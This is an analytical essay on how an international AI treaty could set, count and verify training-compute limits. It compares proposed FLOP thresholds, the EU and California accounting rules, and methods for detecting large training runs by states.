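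If a single dangerous model could do irreversible harm, the argument about timing is a persuasive reason to choose a measure that is available early, but it does not make that measure accurate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that compute is loosely linked to capability, and that the link is tighter when a treaty restricts progress in algorithms. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

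The argument also does not show that 10^24 FLOP is the right figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that "nobody knows" how high a threshold would be too high. Scaling laws are of limited help because they predict loss, not dangerous abilities, and assume that methods and data quality stay the same, when both have been improving quickly. States that adopted the draft would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that existed before the agreement.

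The Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to this uncertainty with caution, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff. It sets the limit below the training compute of models that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The institute also intends the margin to allow for improvements in method during the year or two before an agreement could take effect.

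Some of that margin has probably gone already. The commentary describes the limit as safe for the algorithms of mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in October 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which is the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

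### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, chip time would cost about $700,000 for a run of 10^24 FLOP and about $700 million for one of 10^27. The proposals differ much less in purpose. In his subtitle, Aguirre calls for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks.

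The thresholds differ partly because the proposals treat the present frontier differently. Scher and colleagues want new models to use less training compute than dozens of existing ones. A limit of 10^27 is above every public estimate mentioned so far, the highest of which is about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 3 and Grok 4, so it would have let developers continue for a while. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest runs passed 10^27 in early 2026, though no public estimate confirms this.

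Comparing only the outright bans also exaggerates the practical difference between the proposals. Miotti and Aguirre would both require a licence above 10^25 FLOP. An authority that refused every licence would in effect impose a ban at 10^25, only ten times higher than the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, while an authority that granted licences freely would allow runs a thousand times larger. The difference therefore depends on licensing policy, which the thresholds do not determine.

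A higher limit is also easier to monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The institute gave this little weight, though it concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Miotti's proposal requires licences for clusters of about 100 H100s or more, and Aguirre's for clusters of about 1,000 or more.

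None of these considerations establishes how many operations correspond to a given level of danger. An earlier draft treaty on which Miotti worked banned systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated them from 10^21. Training methods have since improved, which should have lowered a limit based on danger, but his later proposal set the ban a thousand times higher. The change probably reflects a different view of how much risk to take, or of what governments would accept. Negotiators would still have to make a political choice about the limit, because these documents don't provide a technical answer.

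### A limit of 10^26 and the state in second place

A treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the laws of California and New York, would fall between the proposals. The first models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, probably crossed it in 2025. A treaty that banned only training above this limit would let the owners of such models keep using them, while barring everyone else from training at the same scale.

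How long this advantage lasted would depend on training methods. To match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using only 10^26 FLOP, a developer would need methods five times as efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, that would take about 18 months. The owner of the older model could use the same methods, but its new runs would face the same limit, so its lead in raw compute would gradually lose its value. A ban on research into better methods would slow or stop this, making the FLOP limit most durable but also preserving the leader's advantage for longest.

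An agreement that froze countries' current positions in AI would probably benefit the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A freeze would require China to give up its chance of overtaking. A government that sees AI as a source of military and economic power has a strong reason to refuse a deal that keeps it second, even if it trusts its rival to comply.

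The best reply is that both sides would give something up. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan, presumably because the United States could no longer extend its lead if it couldn't train larger models. And if superintelligence would endanger every country, China would be better off stopping in second place than taking the lead while development continues. This reply depends on Chinese leaders sharing that fear. If they expect advanced AI to be powerful but controllable, the agreement mostly protects their rival's position.

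States have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Japan agreed to a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that 191 states have joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and then tested one. That record may count as a success in limiting nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not need the consent of one particular state in second place. An AI agreement without China would leave out the United States' closest competitor.

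Negotiators could try to make the starting position more equal, but each option has a drawback. A limit of 10^27 would let China match the largest models whose training compute has been publicly estimated, but it would also let American companies train larger ones. Forbidding the use of existing models above the limit would remove the leader's advantage directly. However, Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training, and they consider it infeasible to withdraw models whose weights are already public. The leader could also share its best models with its rival, but it would then be giving away the capability it had hoped to keep to itself.

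### What governments have accepted

No government is known to have accepted an international ban on training above any number of operations.

The United States and China have agreed to an official dialogue on AI, but this does not require either country to limit its training runs. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that a state can follow while training models of any size.

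Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose that states begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement in stages.

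## What counts towards the total

Honest experts might not currently count a training run's FLOP in the same way, although using a FLOP total as the test of breach assumes that they would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty depends on such totals, concedes that "some technical ambiguities" remain in FLOP accounting and that the thresholds need a more precise definition.

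The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the most detailed counting instructions so far. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. California's SB 53 has a much shorter definition, in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Its total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

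### Operations required and operations performed

The 6 × N × D estimate counts the operations that a model's design requires, but chips often perform more. During the forward pass they produce intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard and recompute them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter for each token to eight. In a run that requires 8 × 10^25 operations, the chips would then perform about 1.07 × 10^26, so the run would exceed a limit of 10^26 only if the repeated operations count.

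Paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines lets developers leave out recomputation, which means repeating calculations to save memory. California's definition does not mention recomputation, but the phrase "a quantity of computing power" could cover it. If the limit is meant to track capability, excluding recomputation makes sense because recomputation does not improve the model. But an inspector who measures activity on the chips gets a total that includes recomputation and has to find out how much to subtract.

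Developers in Europe may estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware. Paragraph 127 gives the hardware formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed the chips achieve. At peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The total would be 1.03 × 10^26 at 40 per cent utilisation and 9.0 × 10^25 at 35 per cent. Engineers report utilisation both with and without counting recomputed operations, so a treaty that used this formula would have to say which it meant.

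Under paragraph 123, developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 per cent, and they should record their assumptions. The Commission allows such a wide margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. A treaty could require a much more accurate figure after a run, when the developer can look up how many tokens the model processed.

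The parties must also decide how to count low-precision arithmetic. Chips can represent numbers with 16, 8 or fewer bits, and they work faster with fewer. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Paragraph 125 counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and California's definition has no weighting either. American export controls on chips instead multiply the number of operations by their length in bits. If a treaty did the same, with 16 bits as the standard, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 8-bit operations would count as 7.5 × 10^25.

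A treaty is safer if it counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. If training in 8 bits produces nearly as good a model, counting each 8-bit operation as half would let developers do almost twice as much useful training under the same limit. Inspectors would still have difficulty counting operations, because they cannot tell from the hours a chip ran which precision it used.

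### Failed runs and experiments

Developers do many smaller training runs before a large one, and some large runs fail. Paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The same reasoning would exclude an abandoned run if the developer then started again from scratch. If the developer instead resumed from a saved copy of the weights, the compute used to produce that copy would count, because it contributed to the final model.

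This exclusion works for a law about models that companies put on the market. In a treaty, the limit would also have to apply to each abandoned or experimental run separately, because a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP produces weights that a state could use, whatever the developer calls the run.

Small experiments are harder to count. They can lead to better methods, which let a later run achieve more under the same limit. But adding their compute to one model's total would be arbitrary, since the same lesson may improve many models. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by restricting the research itself.

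The guidelines also exclude "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, so testing a model for dangers does not use up any of a developer's allowance. The word "purely" matters because a developer can save a model's answers to test questions and train on them later. The test has then produced training data, and only the developer's records would show this.

### Post-training and synthetic data

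In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training compute and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much, with about 14 per cent the highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model. They also argued that if fine-tuning counted, developers would have to measure again whenever someone fine-tuned a model. Their argument that fine-tuning adds little compute is weaker now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which a treaty that counted only pre-training would not limit.

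Like California's definition, Recital 111 of the AI Act, which helps to interpret the law's articles, covers more than pre-training. It includes work intended to enhance a model "prior to deployment", such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission goes further in paragraph 31, which tells developers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release.

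President Biden's order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed including it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They had found that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of that compute produced a statistically significant improvement in performance of about 2 per cent. Under their rule, developers would not have to record every small adjustment, but the counted total would jump at 15 per cent. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 14 per cent more in fine-tuning would count as 9 × 10^25, although the true total is 1.03 × 10^26. With 16 per cent, it would count as 1.04 × 10^26. A treaty should avoid this jump by counting all fine-tuning compute.

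Synthetic data, or training data that a model has generated, can take more compute to produce than to train on. Paragraph 120 of the guidelines gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the data are not public, the developer must count the operations that generated all 100. Suppose the samples are equally long and the generating model is the same size as the model being trained. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the 100 samples require 200 units of compute and one round of training on the chosen 10 requires 60. A rule that counted only the training would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

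Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights based on how those attempts score. A treaty that includes "reinforcement learning" should specify whether the total covers the attempts as well as the adjustments. For its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" (paragraph 118), while its 10^25 threshold uses the wider cumulative total.

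Some companies object to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the requirement to be removed. It argued that this compute has no direct connection with the data in the final training mixture, since developers are unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset. Paragraph 120 addresses part of this objection by counting discarded samples too. A company may also use one dataset for several models, so a treaty would have to specify whether all the compute used to generate it counts towards each model. Counting it in full for each is simpler and prevents a developer from reducing its total by dividing the compute among minor models.

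The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This is reasonable for data a developer found online, but a developer could publish its own dataset to reduce its total. A treaty could close this gap by requiring developers to count any data they generated or commissioned, even if they published it.

### Models made from other models

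Developers can also merge the weights of several trained models into one, for instance by averaging them. Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, the new model's total includes the compute used to train all the weights that go into it. If a developer merged four models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The same paragraph applies when a developer starts a new training run from existing weights.

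Paragraph 122 sets a different rule for distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It excludes the compute used to train the stronger model but counts the compute used to generate the outputs if the data are private. A treaty limit would apply separately to the stronger model's training run, unless that run predated the treaty or took place in a state outside it.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust the total for such methods, allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model through distillation or related techniques. For model expansion, in which the developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, they suggest allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent. An expanded model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP in all would then count as 6.3 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. They acknowledge that their estimates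 come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings.

Such adjustments might help a domestic regulator choose models for closer study, but they are unsuitable for deciding whether a party has breached the treaty. They are meant to make the number a better guide to capability, but they replace a count of operations with an expert estimate, on which the two sides could easily disagree. Negotiators worried about these methods would do better to count the actual operations and lower the limit.

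Existing rules also cover who is responsible when one company further trains another's model. In Europe, under paragraph 63 of the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, paragraph 64 substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission wanted to avoid placing heavy duties on everyone who adapts a model.

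A treaty that borrowed the one-third rule would leave a large gap. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and four others in turn each add 1.8 × 10^25, or 30 per cent of the original. None of the four exceeds a third, but the final model has taken 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed figure instead. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a rule for anyone who fine-tuned a "covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Because the starting model had to be covered already, the rule would not have applied to someone who added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25.

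SB 53 counts the compute used for later modifications as well as the original run, which is closer to what a treaty needs. But its duties fall on developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum. It is less clear how this applies to a company that makes a small change to someone else's very large model.

### When separate pieces of work form one run

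A developer could try to stay under the limit by splitting one large project into smaller ones. It might train for a month, stop, and then continue under another name or pass the model to a partner. It might also train several copies in parallel and merge them later. All these projects could comply if the treaty applies the limit separately to each continuous session on a cluster. Using separate training sites makes the training harder to detect, but it need not change how much compute counts towards the total.

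The treaty could instead attach the total to the model's weights:

total = operations in the latest stage + operations behind any weights it started from or absorbed + operations that generated its private training data

Each operation should count only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each with another 10^25 FLOP and merges them. The correct total is 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the full histories of both copies would count the base model twice, giving 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and making a compliant developer appear to be in violation.

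This rule requires a history for every set of weights that a developer keeps or transfers. The entry for each stage would list the earlier weights it used, the data, the number and type of chips, the hours they ran and the number format they used. If a model generated any of the data, the entry would also need to count the tokens it produced, including any the developer discarded. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights, could link each entry to one exact version of the model. A company that sold or lent the model to another would have to pass on the history with it.

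Records of chip use could help check these histories. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a customer can use several cloud companies or its own chips, so one company's tally may be far below the model's total.

If companies in two countries help train the same model, the treaty must also specify which state is responsible for crossing the limit. Suppose a company in one country trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and a company in another country trains it further with 3 × 10^25. It is natural to hold the second state responsible, because the training on its territory took the model past the limit of 10^26 and the first state could not prevent that. If the companies planned the project together,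 both states should be responsible, because the companies could otherwise do the last stage of training wherever enforcement was weakest.

The European Commission decides such questions case by case. Under paragraph 51, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. When one company fine-tunes another's model through an online service, the Commission considers who controls the weights. A regulator can settle these cases after studying the facts, but rival states would need answers in advance.

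A running total can also cross the limit through small additions. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^24 every three months will pass 10^26 in the fifth quarter. The treaty could reset the total after some years, but then a state could wait for the reset and resume training. Keeping the full total is more consistent, although it would eventually force companies to stop updating a model and train a replacement. Models that exceeded the limit before the treaty need a separate allowance, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because otherwise any further training would be a breach.

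No rule based on weights covers every combination of models. A developer could train five specialist models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each and use a small program to send each question to the right one. Users would have access to a system trained with a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer would not have merged any weights. The treaty could count the models' training compute together if the developer had designed them as one system. Inspectors would then have to judge the developer's intentions, which a numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

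### One project under two rules

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP but does not define a run. A company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

| Rule | Pre-training | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive: everything that contributes to the model | 7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
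| Narrow: pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not counted | 7 × 10^25 | No |

The company's government uses the narrow rule and declares that the total is 30 per cent below the limit. Its rival uses the inclusive rule and finds that the total is 20 per cent above it. Inspectors could not settle the dispute by verifying the company's records, because the two governments agree on the facts and disagree only about which compute to count.

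California's definition leads to a third result because it includes reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data. If the compute used to generate that data does not count, the total is exactly 10^26 operations, and the law does not apply because it covers only models above that figure.

The European guidelines support the inclusive total, but the 30 per cent error they allow would leave the result uncertain. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^26 could report 9.3 × 10^25, because the true figure is within 30 per cent of the reported one. A treaty with the same tolerance would therefore need a trigger well above the limit, even if both sides used the inclusive rule.

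### How much drafting can settle

The parties can remove the whole disagreement in this example by stating in the treaty which stages count. They can also write rules for recomputation, number formats, discarded data and merged models, and test all the rules on sample projects before signing. Some choices will be arbitrary, but two honest accountants with the same records should then arrive at close to the same total.

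The choice of counting rule will still be political, because it changes what the limit allows. A limit of 10^26 operations may be much looser if it covers only pre-training than if it covers everything. A state whose companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning gains from the narrower definition. Negotiators therefore have to settle the number and the counting rule together.

They could also set separate limits for pre-training and later stages, so that no one had to add up the compute from each. But developers could then argue about where one stage ended and another began. The European Commission avoided that problem in paragraph 23 by treating everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model.

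A treaty's wording cannot make up for missing information. The original developer of a published model may never have disclosed how much compute it used for training, so a company that trains the model further has to use an estimate. The treaty can assign a default figure, as the Commission does for modified models, but this only settles how the model is treated legally, and the figure may be far from the compute actually used.

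New methods will also create cases that the drafters did not foresee. The Commission considered a complete list of countable activities infeasible and expects its list of exclusions to change. A treaty could let a technical body rule on a new method before anyone uses it in a large run. If a ruling needed both the United States and China to agree, either could block it, so the treaty would need a default. Counting disputed operations until the body decided otherwise would prevent developers from exploiting the delay.

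An inclusive rule also counts work that is hard to recognise from outside. A cluster generating training data performs much the same operations as one answering customers' questions. The parties can easily tell the two apart if they have honest records, but otherwise a state may know how many operations its rival's chips performed and not how many of them count towards the total.

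## Detecting a run above the threshold, at one site or at many

Even if two governments agree exactly which operations count towards the total, each still has to find out what the other has done. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could estimate the yield of a Soviet nuclear test, but no instrument can count a rival's operations from a distance. A foreign observer can see only buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment. To decide whether these point to a forbidden run, the observer has to convert the treaty's threshold into a number of chips running for a certain time.

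### From operations to buildings

The conversion starts with a chip's useful speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a target of above 40 per cent utilisation for training. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per H100, so 10,000 of them would draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
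|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times assume that the chips work without interruption. At 30 per cent utilisation, every run would take a third longer. The times in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are shorter by a factor of about two and a half, because they correspond to a useful speed equal to the H100's full 16-bit peak.

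The same training run takes fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a peak 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 129 days. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a measured speed of 1.3 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s for 12,288 GB300s, a later chip, training a model of two trillion parameters. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 89 days and a run of 10^25 takes about nine.

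The power needed for a run has changed much less. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts supports about 3.7 million GB200 chips, or 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the site's overhead. If a GB300 needs about as much, a 10 MW site can hold only 3,700 of them and would take about 295 days to reach 10^26, almost the same time as with 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI's assumptions about speed, which imply 8-bit arithmetic, would cut this to about 190 days. The comparison is rough because the power figures for the two generations may cover different overheads, but it suggests that monitors should measure a site's size in megawatts rather than chips.

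A training run's FLOP total does not determine the size of the site, since a site with half as many chips can reach the same total in twice the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the useful speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under four days. A building that large would be hard to miss, but its size would not show when such a run took place.

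### What an observer can see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be supervised. States would then have to stop supervised facilities from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go only to supervised facilities, and find existing undeclared chips.

They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even if the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor supervised chips individually and, in the worst case, cut the power to a whole facility. New chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would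 have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began.

That search becomes much harder as facilities get smaller. The best visual clue to a data centre is its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery that would look odd on a building of that size. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

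Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable from about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much less so below that. They caution that this figure rests on a single open study, Joshua Clymer's test of his program for recognising data centres. The program identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where detection stops working. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities.

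The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a state were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A cluster in this range would take 29 to 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so detection is most uncertain at the sizes that matter most for a limit at that level.

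Innocent sites could also cause many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China and many that companies run for their own use. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw similar amounts of power around the clock. A satellite image of a large, hot building is therefore a reason to ask what the site is for, but it is far from being evidence of a breach.

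Sales and ownership records offer another way to search. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, though its survey of large data centres had located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But a million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

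Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful about searching for buildings. They think it may work if the only sites that matter are those with more than 50,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. For smaller sites, they recommend tracking chips from the factory. They argue that secret data centres may be too easy to build, and that many separate sites may be able to carry out a single run together.

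### From capacity to use

Finding a facility shows how much computing it could do, but not what it was used for. The same 10,000 chips could be used for a year to train one model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Ansari notes that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often detection based on power consumption would raise a false alarm. The data traffic most typical of training stays on the network inside the building.

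On-site inspectors could establish much more. They could count the chips, check serial numbers against a registry, install cameras to show that no chips were added or removed, and monitor everything that passed through the gates. The START treaty on nuclear weapons included continuous monitoring of this kind. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could begin counting chips within a year if governments let them in.

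A chip count gives the largest number of operations a site could have performed. An operator can prove compliance by showing how it used most of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, call this method compute accounting. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors confirmed that 80 per cent of the chip-hours went to permitted work, the rest would allow at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below a limit of 10^26. The operator of a site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for about 92 per cent of its chip-hours to show that it had stayed below that limit. For a limit of 10^24, it would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent.

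If the inspectors assumed 40 per cent utilisation and the operator secretly achieved 50, the unexplained hours would contain a quarter more operations than the inspectors had allowed for. Baker and colleagues list estimating a cluster's best possible utilisation among the open problems. Until researchers solve this problem, a cautious inspector would have to assume very high utilisation during the unexplained hours, so an honest operator would have to explain a larger share of its hours.

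Inspectors could confirm how the chips were used by having some of the declared work repeated. An operator might hand over a saved copy of a half-trained model, with the code and data for the next stretch of training. A computing centre that both governments trusted would repeat that stretch and check that it produced the declared result. Ideally, the centre would report only whether the two results matched, so that the inspecting government learned nothing else about the model. The same program can produce slightly different results each time it runs, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences.

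The main obstacle to this method is that the operator has to send its code and model to the trusted centre. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this material to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Repeating declared work also reveals nothing directly about undeclared work, so it has to be combined with a full count of chip-hours to show that little time was left for anything else.

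| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Assessment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting registered chips | How many chips a declared site holds | Within a year, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Available now | Ansari |
| Classifying work by power and network use | Whether a cluster is probably training | Available where operators cooperate; unproven against evasion | Ansari |
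| Repeating declared work | That the work took place as described | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for false records | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps and sensors beside chips | Whether activity matches the declaration | Needs design, manufacture and testing | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

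A meter inside each chip would come closest to providing the measurement a FLOP threshold requires. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can access them, so a rival would have little reason to trust the readings. Ansari finds that the hardware tools a treaty needs most are generally the least mature.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually detect a violation alone. One uses security features built into chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start these three soonest, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The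 scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

The six layers apply to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, so the scheme suits a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 much better than one of 10^24.

### Telling training from inference

A treaty that let countries keep using their existing models would leave most data centres running, so inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted inference on the same chips. Ansari cites classifiers that, in cooperative conditions, recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to evade detection, and under a treaty they would have to work against a government with a large budget.

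Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could defeat many methods that rely only on outside measurements. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, which the operator would have to reveal only once. An inspector could confirm that a cluster was running inference, record its power use, and later check that the pattern had not changed.

They consider limiting the connections between chips more promising. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data about how the model should change. For inference, a small group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model and needs to send out little more than text. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and operators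 could build the system with existing technology. But it might prevent some permitted uses, such as running models that work with images or video.

Such a limit would reveal less about models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Much of the compute in this kind of training goes into attempts at a task, which the model generates by inference. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run from Prime Intellect, the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A treaty that counts every operation contributing to a model would count these attempts, but a cluster restricted to inference could still generate them. Inspectors would have to know what happened to the attempts after they left the cluster.

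### One run at several large sites

Limits on connections also become less reliable as developers learn to train models with less communication. Developers usually divide a training run by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the current batch of data. Each group calculates how the model should change, and the groups exchange these results, called gradients, before the next step. A large run can involve hundreds of thousands of steps, so the groups need very fast links.

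Companies can provide such links between their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several frontier models have already been trained with compute from more than one data centre. In an experiment, Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters on roughly 3,000 chips across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

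Epoch AI modelled a training run spread across 23 hypothetical data centres beside existing power stations in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre-optic cable. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and communication would add at most five days to the run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to operate.

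Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 MW, so satellites could find them all. But an observer could no longer treat each site as a separate run. A limit on the speed of one cluster, as in the proposals by Miotti and Aguirre, would have to apply to linked sites together. Inspectors would also have to add up the computation that different sites, possibly in different countries, had contributed to the same model.

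### Training over the internet

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for sites to exchange data at every training step. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way over home connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, the model performed only slightly worse, and the sites needed about 500 times less bandwidth.

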